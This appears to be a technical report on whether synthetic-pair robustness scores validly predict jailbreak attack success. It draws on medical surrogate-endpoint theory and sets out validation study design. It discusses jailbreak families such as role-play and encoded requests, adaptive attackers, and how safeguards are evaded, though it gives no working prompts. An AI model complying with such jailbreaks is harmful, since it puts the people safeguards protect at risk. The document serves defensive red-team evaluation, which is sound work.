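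Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate of the true correlation. This estimate helps show whether the idea behind a score is right, but it doesn't make the score any better for a team that has to use it with its errors.

### A shared judge can make it larger

If the same judge produces both the robustness score and the attack success rate, their errors aren't independent. For example, a model might begin most of its answers with an apology, whether or not it goes on to comply. A judge that often mistakes apologies for refusals will give that model high safety margins on synthetic pairs and a low attack success rate, so the two measures will agree partly because they share the judge's error.

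Suppose both measures run in the same direction, with higher values meaning safer, and a share $s$ of the variation in each comes from the judge's errors about particular models. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the parts that the judge got right, and the errors are unrelated to those parts, then

$$r_{\text{same judge}} = (1-s)\rho + s \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{separate judges}} = (1-s)\rho$$

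The second formula assumes that the two judges' errors are unrelated. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $s = 0.3$, the correlation is 0.65 with a shared judge and 0.35 with separate ones. Even if the score had no relation to attacks, a shared judge would still produce a correlation of 0.3. Li and colleagues used Perspective API on both sides of their image test, so the shared judge could explain some of the agreement they found.

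Using a second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Schwinn and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on the answers that all the other judges had misjudged. Three of the judges were 51–59% accurate overall but 17–30% accurate on those answers. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human labels.

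## Why a correlation can fail once a defence or an attacker changes

Most published correlations between robustness scores and attack success compare different models, each tested without modification. A defence team usually plans to change one model and wants to know whether a higher score afterwards means that fewer jailbreaks will succeed. A correlation across existing models doesn't establish this, even if it is strong and accurately measured.

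### Safety training as a common cause

If the same safety training makes a model both safer on ordinary requests and harder to jailbreak, the score and the attack success rate will be correlated across models even if neither affects the other. For example, if the amount of safety training has a correlation of 0.9 with both the score and resistance to attack, and nothing else connects the score to resistance, then the correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

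The 0.81 correlation is still useful if the team plans to do more of the same safety training, because that training affects both measures and should improve both. But if the team adds an input filter, the amount of safety training stays the same, so the correlation gives no reason to expect the two measures to move together.

Such a common cause could partly explain the published Retention Score results. LLaVA's lead in the text test may come from the safety training of its Llama 2 base model. In Li and colleagues' image test, the strong overall correlation came almost entirely from differences between the models and didn't hold consistently within each model, where safety training is constant.

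### Strong models that differ little

A team choosing between models will usually consider only strong candidates, whose scores are close together. If the scores of the candidates spread only $u$ times as widely as those of all models, a correlation of $r$ across all models shrinks to

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

This assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter everywhere. With $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.25$, the correlation among the candidates is 0.46. If the data are normally distributed, a score with a correlation of 0.9 puts two random models in the right order about 86% of the time, and a score with a correlation of 0.46 does so about 65% of the time.

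The score is as accurate among the candidates as it is across all models. Suppose attack success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across all models. Predictions from the score then have a typical error of about 9 points in both groups. But among the candidates, the score accounts for differences of only about 4.5 points, so the typical error is twice as large as those differences. Random measurement error adds to the problem, since it makes up more of the variation when models are similar. A narrow range is still less of a threat to the team's plan than a common cause, because a given rise in the score still predicts the same average fall in attack success.

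The closest published example is from Beyer and colleagues, who found a weak linear fit when they used plain requests as a proxy among variants of Llama 3 8B. The example is imperfect because plain requests ranked those variants no worse than the other proxies did.

### Tuning to the score

The most serious problem arises when a team designs a defence to improve the score. In this invented example, the team tests a chatbot on 100 harmful requests and 20 paraphrases of each. The chatbot refuses 95 of the original requests but only 1,400 of the 2,000 paraphrases. The team therefore trains it to treat every paraphrase like its original, and this works perfectly. The judge is certain about every answer, so a refusal has a margin of 1 and a harmful answer counts as zero.

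| Invented example | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases refused | 1,400 of 2,000 | 1,900 of 2,000 |
| Score | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 40% |

The attack success rate stays at 40% because the jailbreaks aren't ordinary paraphrases, and the training didn't affect how the chatbot responds to them. Suppose that, among existing models, the attack success rate was 8 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 on the score. The team would then expect a rate of about 15% after the training.

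The defence has some value, since the model now refuses more often when someone happens to reword a harmful request. The team used the test as intended, to find a weakness and fix it, but after that the score no longer measured what it had measured in other models.

A milder version occurs whenever a team tries many defences and keeps the one with the highest score. If half of the variation in the defences' scores comes from effects unrelated to attacks, on average about half of the winner's lead will too.

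### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints. These are quicker measures, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that researchers often use because a trial that waits for patients to die or lose their sight can take years. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome, and a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome doesn't guarantee that.

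Their best-known example concerns a type of irregular heartbeat. People who have it are almost four times as likely to die from heart complications, so doctors expected drugs that suppress it to save lives. US regulators approved three such drugs for patients with severe or life-threatening symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether the drugs reduced deaths.

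The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose irregular beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a matching placebo (3.0%), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The two drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though every patient in the comparison had improved on the surrogate measure, suppression of irregular beats.

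Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail. Each has a plausible counterpart for robustness scores:

| In medicine | For a robustness score |
|---|---|
| The surrogate accompanies the disease but isn't part of what causes the outcome | Safety training produces both safe answers to paraphrases and resistance to jailbreaks |
| The treatment affects only the cause that the surrogate reflects, and other causes remain | A defence fixes ordinary rewordings, but encoded requests still work |
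| The treatment works in a way that the surrogate doesn't reflect | A filter that recognises jailbreaks stops attacks without raising the score |
| The treatment has unintended effects unrelated to the disease | A defence creates a new weakness |

In the third row, a team that relied on the score would reject a good defence. Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects the most important. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which deaths from coronary heart disease fell by an average of 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. Ehghaghi and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B are similar, in that extra safety training made one attack less successful and another more successful, and no single score could have predicted both changes.

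### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is valid if testing whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He derived two conditions for checking this. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the outcome, they are, in simplified notation,

$$f(T\mid S)\neq f(T) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(T\mid S,Z)=f(T\mid S)$$

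where $f$ is a probability distribution. The first condition requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. By the second, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome.

For jailbreaks, $Z$ is whether a model has the defence, $S$ is its score and $T$ is its attack success rate. A correlation across existing models supports only the first condition. The second condition is that defended and undefended models with the same score are equally easy to jailbreak. The invented chatbot fails this condition because attacks on it succeed 40% of the time, while attacks on undefended models with the same score would succeed about 15% of the time.

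Prentice's definition applies only to the treatments under comparison. A measure based on blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but he thought it unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, partly because a large trial had reduced smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

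*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, even if the two correlate perfectly within each treatment group. Suppose that the attack success rate is always 4 times the share of failed paraphrases for undefended models, and always 10 times that share for models with a certain defence. The correlation is then perfect within each group. But if the defence cuts a model's failed paraphrases from 10% to 5%, its attack success rate rises from 40% to 50%.

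A robustness score that works for one type of defence could mislead about another, just as a treatment's effect on cholesterol can mislead about its effect on the heart. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and similar events. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events.

The same issue arises when the surrogate is an AI model's prediction. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from electrocardiograms. To evaluate a treatment with this model, the predictions must be accurate and the treatment must change the risk through a mechanism that the model captures.

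### Comparing effects across trials

Prentice's second condition is hard to verify, because failing to find a remaining treatment effect doesn't prove that there is none. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) therefore proposed measuring two relationships, each expressed as an $R^2$. The patient-level $R^2$ measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome agree after adjusting for treatment. The trial-level $R^2$ measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across many trials.

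| Surrogate | Outcome | Groups compared | Patient-level $R^2$ | Trial-level $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until ovarian cancer progresses | Survival time | 50 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Change in eyesight after 6 months | Change in eyesight after 12 months | 36 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Buyse and colleagues accepted the cancer surrogate and rejected the eyesight one. The eyesight surrogate's trial-level $R^2$ of 0.69 corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, which is higher than most correlations reported for robustness scores without calibration. The cancer data came from only four trials, too few for the method, so they mostly compared individual treatment centres. They write that even with a good result, applying the surrogate to a new treatment involves a "leap of faith" that has to rest mainly on biological reasoning.

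The same test can be written for defences. Let $\Delta S_i$ be the change in score that defence $i$ causes, and $\Delta A_i$ the change it causes in the attack success rate. One can then fit

$$\Delta A_i = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta S_i + e_i$$

The score is a good surrogate if $\beta$ is clearly negative, $\alpha$ is close to zero, and the errors $e_i$ are small compared with the changes that matter to the team. If $\alpha$ is far from zero, defences typically change attack success even when they don't change the score.

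Evaluators can test the same model with and without a defence, whereas doctors can't observe a patient both taking and not taking a drug at once. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to offline evaluation of systems built on language models. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a synthetic-pair score across a range of defences. Gemini's filter settings would have suited one, since each setting changes the defences of the same system, but Li and colleagues measured only the scores at those settings and ran no attacks.

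### Evidence from vision modules and safety training

The closest available test is Li and colleagues' comparison of three vision-language models with the language models they were built on. Adding a vision module changes an existing model, though it isn't a defence, and they measured its effect on both Retention-T and attack success. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Change in Retention-T | Change in attack success | Rise in attack success per 0.1 lost on the score |
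|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | -0.0017 | -0.2 points | Changes too small to compare |
| LLaVA | -0.0872 | +8.4 points | 9.6 points |
| InstructBLIP | -0.1658 | +55.9 points | 33.7 points |

Larger losses on the score go with larger increases in attack success. The MiniGPT-4 result is also reassuring, because neither measure changed much. A team tracking only the score would have correctly identified InstructBLIP's vision module as the most damaging.

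The sizes of the changes don't match, though. A prediction based on how much each lost point on the score mattered for LLaVA would have given a rise of 16 points for InstructBLIP, 40 fewer than the actual rise. The $R^2$ across the three changes is 0.84, but three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would give a value at least that high about a quarter of the time.

The three changes also differ, because LLaVA's developers retrained its language model together with the vision module, while MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP keep their language models frozen. All three changes either weakened the model or made little difference. None of the developers was trying to raise Retention-T, so the comparison can't show what would happen with a defence tuned to the score.

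Beyer and colleagues' checkpoints provide better evidence about actual safety training. The proxies broadly tracked attack success as circuit-breaker training progressed, and because the checkpoints come from one model, differences between developers or base models can't explain the result. But the checkpoints differ only in how much of one defence they received. The proxies were also quick attacks and plain requests, not synthetic-pair scores, and the training wasn't designed to improve them. A team can reasonably use plain requests to follow similar training on a similar model, but the result gives little reason to trust plain requests, or a synthetic-pair score, for a different type of defence.

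### Attackers who adapt

Attackers study defences and look for ways around them. Defences that looked strong on fixed tests have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports this for 12 well-known defences, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across several types of defence.

The attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a surrogate too. Suppose a defence reduces it from 40% to 10%, but attackers who adapt to the defence still succeed 35% of the time. A score that perfectly predicted the 30-point fall would be a valid surrogate for results on the fixed test but a very poor one for the risk after release.

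Attackers may not need a new method to get past a defence. Xu and colleagues note that two attacks with similar success rates can exploit quite different weaknesses and need different defences. If two attacks each succeed on the same 40 of 100 requests, a defence could block the first completely and still leave all 40 open to the second. A team that tested only the first attack would record a fall in its success rate from 40% to zero.

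## What a defence team should test before relying on a score

A validation study has to start from the decision the score will inform, because a score that helps a team pick the best of ten checkpoints may be useless for deciding whether to release that checkpoint. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which applies ideas from psychological testing to AI evaluation, recommends that evaluators state the claim they want to make before they look for evidence. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) similarly has organisations base their tests on their own objectives.

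### Four decisions and their costliest errors

| Decision | What the score has to predict | Costliest error |
|---|---|---|
| Screening checkpoints | The order of versions of one model | Discarding the most resistant version |
| Comparing vendors | The order of different companies' finished products | Buying the more vulnerable product |
| Setting a filter threshold | Which prompts will succeed, at a fixed rate of false alarms | Letting successful attacks through |
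| Approving a release | The attack success rate, or the effort an attack takes, near the permitted limit | Releasing a vulnerable system |

A misleading score does the least harm when a team uses it only to screen checkpoints before attacking them. The attacks should expose a weak checkpoint that passes the screen, but a strong one that the team discards will never be tested. A team should therefore keep several of the highest-scoring checkpoints. The most relevant statistic is how often these include the checkpoint that best resists attacks.

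Comparing vendors is harder because tests with real attacks often can't show which of two products is more robust, so they can't confirm that a score ranks the two correctly. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* ran 250 trials on each of seven models and found a significant difference for only 14 of the 21 pairs, without correcting for the number of comparisons. A buyer needs about 290 independent trials per product for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 20% and 30%, and about 680 for rates of 10% and 15%.

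To test a filter, the team needs labels for whether each attack worked and a lot of benign traffic. If the team can accept false alarms on 0.1% of benign prompts, the threshold in a sample of 1,000 benign prompts depends on a single prompt. With 30,000, about 30 prompts lie above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate is uncertain by roughly a fifth of its value. The team should count an attack as successful only if it gets past the filter and also gets a harmful answer, as Kramár and colleagues do.

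A release decision requires the most evidence. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through such a decision for a hypothetical developer. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long its members spend evading the safeguards. The developer uses those times to estimate the risk from the assistant, and releases the assistant only if the risk is below a threshold.

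In their model, a person who makes $Q$ requests a day needs $r/Q$ days for $r$ requests, and evading the safeguards adds $E(r)$ days. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the person's chances of causing the harm after $t$ days, without and with safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

Someone who makes three requests a day needs 20 days for 60 requests. If evasion adds 40 days, they have the same chance of success after 60 days as they would have had after 20 without safeguards, and many people will give up before then. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A robustness score of 1.1 can't replace $E(r)$ in this model, because it isn't measured in days and nobody has established how the two are related.

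### Official guidance and standard attacks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and against which attackers, then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and finally decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute also wants third parties to gather or review the evidence. A team can follow the same order when validating a score.

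Other guidance mostly doesn't address this problem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on running and reporting benchmarks, and says that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. The 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network for AI evaluation, excludes red-team and safeguard testing.

Defence teams also have no agreed set of attacks to validate a score against. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, write that language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, which gave research on image classifiers a common baseline. They propose a candidate, a language model trained to write attacks using only the target's answers. It can attack a whole system, including its filters, without modification.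 It is not yet clear whether other researchers will adopt it as a standard.

The MLCommons benchmark is probably the closest thing to a shared test suite, but its published results are too coarse to validate a score. A system gets the grade "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system, so the rates of two systems with that grade can differ almost threefold. Maple and colleagues also withhold each system's results by type of harm, because they can't yet give reliable margins of error. Since the benchmark covers only single text prompts, a team would need its own tests of longer conversations and adaptive attacks.

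### A plan before the data

The team should write down the threat model, hypothesis and analysis before it computes any scores. A usable hypothesis might be that, for products not used in fitting, the score predicts the share of requests broken within 100 attempts to within five percentage points, and more accurately than plain requests do. The team should also specify what result would make it abandon the score. Fixing these choices in advance matters because results can depend heavily on them, as GREAT Score's calibration did on the choice of output function.

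The systems in the study should resemble those the team will deploy, with the same kinds of system prompt, filter and language. A sampling rule helps to prevent researchers from choosing models for convenience. Maple and colleagues ranked open models by downloads and took at most one per vendor in each size class. They also meant to exclude every model that had helped to build or judge the attacks, but they missed one because it was also available under a slightly different name. They plan to compare the underlying checkpoints next time. A team validating a synthetic-pair score should also exclude the model that generated the pairs.

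### Holding out whole families

A defence team should test a score on prompts from new sources, not just new prompts from the same sources. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that testing a safety detector on the source it was trained on overstates its AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The same can happen with attacks. If a team used role-play attacks to choose a score's settings, it will learn little from more role-play attacks about how well the score works on other kinds.

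The team should hold out a whole attack family, model family or type of defence, fit the relationship between the score and jailbreak success on the remaining data, and test whether it holds on the held-out data. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how to combine defences, groups attacks by similarity and picks effective ones to represent each group. These groups could also serve as the held-out attack families.

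The strictest version leaves out one model family, one defence and one attack family at once. With six model families, five defences and four attack families, this leaves only 60 of the 120 combinations for fitting. Despite losing half the data, this is the closest a study can get to testing a new product with a new defence against a new attack. The team can repeat it with different choices and should report the worst result along with the average.

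### Adaptive and human attackers

On a selected subset of the tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers succeeded every time. The human figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show that one person beats one program. It suggests, though, that a validation study with only automated attacks will underestimate some success rates.

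*The Attacker Moves Second* recommends telling human testers how the defences work. When testing a score, the team should also tell them what variations the generator produces, so they can look for weaknesses the score is likely to miss.

A team that tests adaptive attacks should compare them with simple repetition, allowing both the same number of attempts. Kramár and colleagues found that several rounds of adapting a prompt worked no better against their system than repeating the first round. NIST ran experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Based on these experiments, it advises evaluators to adapt their attacks, report results for each task, and count success over repeated attempts.

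### Judges and baselines

Different judges should produce the score and the attack success rate, because shared errors can create a correlation by themselves. A judge that gives a verdict without a confidence value, such as the MLCommons judge, can measure attack success but can't supply a margin.

A defence team should check both judges on answers from every system in the study. In the MLCommons data, human labels varied less between annotators than between the models that wrote the answers, so a check on two or three models may not apply to the rest. Agreement between annotators also depends on the question they are asked. Nine reviewers agreed well on whether an answer was unsafe (reliability 0.88) but less well on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable (0.54) or gave real help with it (0.63).

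If a judge wrongly flags about 10% of harmless answers, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 harmless answers per system. Estimating the share of harmful answers it misses takes a similar number of harmful ones. Few teams can do this for every system, but they could concentrate on those closest to the release limit.

The score has to improve on three simpler predictors of attack success: responses to plain harmful requests, the number of training steps (for checkpoints), and published results from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than 50 harmful requests. The team can predict attack success from these three predictors alone, then add the score and see whether the error on held-out systems falls.

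### Changes as well as levels

Before using a score to evaluate defences, a team has to test whether changes in the score predict changes in attack success. It should attack each model with and without each defence, keeping the requests, judge and number of attempts the same. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, for example, gives attacks the same query budget before and after it adds a defence. It also notes that earlier comparisons, including one of 19 attacks against nine defences, found no defence that was best in every case. Results for each attack family are therefore more informative than an average.

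The study should include training aimed at the score itself and a filter that recognises jailbreaks, because these two kinds of defence are the most likely to stop the score from predicting jailbreak success. The team should also send matched benign requests to every version, to catch defences that refuse everything.

### How many models and trials

Fisher's approximation, which gave the intervals around GREAT Score's correlations, can also give a sample size. If a study observes a rank correlation of $r$, the number of independent models it needs to exclude a lower value $r_0$ with 95% confidence is about

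$$n = 3+1.06\left(\frac{1.96}{z(r)-z(r_0)}\right)^2$$

Here $z(r)$ is Fisher's transformation of $r$, as before, and 1.06 is a standard adjustment factor for rank correlations. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends the transformation when the true correlation is close to 1, as it should be for a useful score.

For an observed correlation of 0.9 and a lower value of 0.7, the $z$ values are 1.472 and 0.867, and the formula gives 14.1, so the study needs 15 models. But even if the true correlation is 0.9, about half of studies with 15 models will observe a correlation below 0.9 and fail to exclude 0.7. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance of excluding 0.7.

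| True correlation | Value to exclude | Models needed if the study observes the true value | Models needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 17 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 15 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 33 | 63 |

The same numbers apply to defences when the study correlates changes, provided that the defences are independent.

Variants of one base model aren't independent. The 24 published models that Beyer and colleagues list come from about 11 base models, made by five companies. If a study has $n$ models with $m$ variants of each base model, a rough formula for the equivalent number of independent models is

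$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_S\,\rho_A}$$

where $\rho_S$ and $\rho_A$ are the shares of the variation in the score and in attack success that come from the base model. With 24 models, four variants of each base and both shares at 0.7, the equivalent number is about 10. The lower end of the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.9 then falls from 0.77 to 0.61.

Researchers can also estimate the correlations between and within clusters separately, using the methods in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (2024) and treating each base model and its variants as a cluster. A buyer comparing vendors needs the correlation between clusters, while a developer screening checkpoints needs the one within a cluster. Either can be low even when the overall correlation is high.

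As with plain requests, if no attack succeeds in 300 independent trials, the true success rate could be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. If the judge misses 16.4% of harmful answers, as the MLCommons judge did on its labelled set, the 1% limit rises to 1.2%. Thirty requests in ten disguises each make 300 trials, but they aren't independent, so the true limit is higher than 1%. The limit also applies only to the attacks that the team ran.

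### An invented release decision

The figures in this example are invented. A team has eight checkpoints of a chatbot and will release one only if attackers can get it to comply with fewer than 10% of 300 harmful requests. The team computes a synthetic-pair score for each checkpoint, then attacks each one with role-play prompts and automated rewriting.

| Checkpoint | Score | Attack success rate |
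|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 35% |
| 6 | 1.02 | 22% |
| 7 | 1.09 | 19% |
| 8 | 1.15 | 9% |

The rank correlation is -0.98, with only checkpoints 4 and 5 out of order. In a straight-line fit, the attack success rate falls by 9.1 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the score, with an average error of 2.1 points. The team correctly picks checkpoint 8.

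The team then trains checkpoint 8 further so that it works better with code and structured files. The new version scores 1.18, and the line predicts an attack success rate of 9%, just under the limit. Should the team release it without another attack evaluation?

The existing data suggest that the team shouldn't rely on the score to approve the new version. The 95% prediction interval for its jailbreak success rate runs from about 0% to 18%, so the score can't show that the rate is below 10%. A rule of approving any checkpoint with a predicted rate below 10% would have rejected all seven vulnerable checkpoints. Even if those checkpoints were independent, that result is compatible with the rule wrongly approving up to 35% of vulnerable ones. If one release candidate in five is vulnerable and the rule approves every safe one, up to 8% of the approved candidates could be vulnerable.

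Suppose a vulnerable release would cost the company $2 million, while a full attack evaluation costs $40,000 and would find the problem. The evaluation is then worth paying for if the chance of a vulnerable release is above 2%. To show that the chance is lower, the team would need about 150 independent approvals without a vulnerable release.

So the team runs the evaluation and adds a new attack family, encoded requests. The two original families succeed on 25 of the 300 requests (8%), close to the prediction. Adding the new family raises the total to 84 (28%; 95% interval, 23% to 33%).

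The extra training had taught the model to read encodings it couldn't read before. Maple and colleagues describe this kind of capability threshold. A model that can't decode a request gives a harmless answer for reasons unrelated to safety, but once it can, the attack works unless safety training covers that encoding. The generator writes ordinary paraphrases, so the new weakness had no effect on the score.

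The team finds no additional successes when it tries the encoded requests on the eight older checkpoints, so the rank correlation across all nine versions is still -0.88. Reporting only this figure would make the score look good, although relying on the score would have led the team to release a system with nearly three times the permitted success rate. The report should also give the 19-percentage-point error on the release candidate and state that approving it was a mistake.

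The team postpones the release and trains the model to refuse harmful encoded requests. It can't use the score to check whether the training worked, because the weakness never lowered the score. Instead, it has to attack the model again with encodings that weren't in the training.

### Rules for use

If a score passes a validation study, a team can use it to choose which checkpoints to attack first, as long as the study covered the kind of training that produced them. It can also use the score to shortlist vendors, treating small differences as ties. To set a filter threshold, the team needs a score validated against successful attacks on the same system. A low score can be a reason to stop a release, but the team shouldn't approve one on a high score alone.

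The team should run a full attack evaluation before every major release, and also when:

- the score is outside the range that the validation study covered, or close to its maximum
- plain requests and the score disagree about whether a system has improved
- the system gains a new ability, such as reading images, using tools or working in another language
- someone changes the system prompt, a filter or the safety training
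- outside testers or users report a jailbreak from a family that the study didn't include

How much of the validation the team needs to repeat depends on what has changed. If the score's judge is updated, the team can rescore saved answers without running new attacks. If the generator changes, the team needs new answers from the old systems but can reuse their attack results. For a new base model or type of defence, the team needs to compute scores and run attacks, both with and without the defence. When a new attack family appears, the team should run it on the systems from the original study as well as the deployed one to check whether the old correlation still holds.

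Some revalidation should happen on a schedule, because attackers may find a weakness before the team hears about it. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after release and allows itself one month to correct a growing risk. In their example simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards becomes available. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a month would be too slow for harms that someone could cause within days.

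Monitoring the score is a poor substitute for these checks. Luo and colleagues cite safety classifiers whose AUROC fell from 0.85 to chance while their average confidence dropped by only 14%. A team should therefore keep attacking a random sample of the systems that score well, and stop using the score if its errors exceed the limit set in the original plan.
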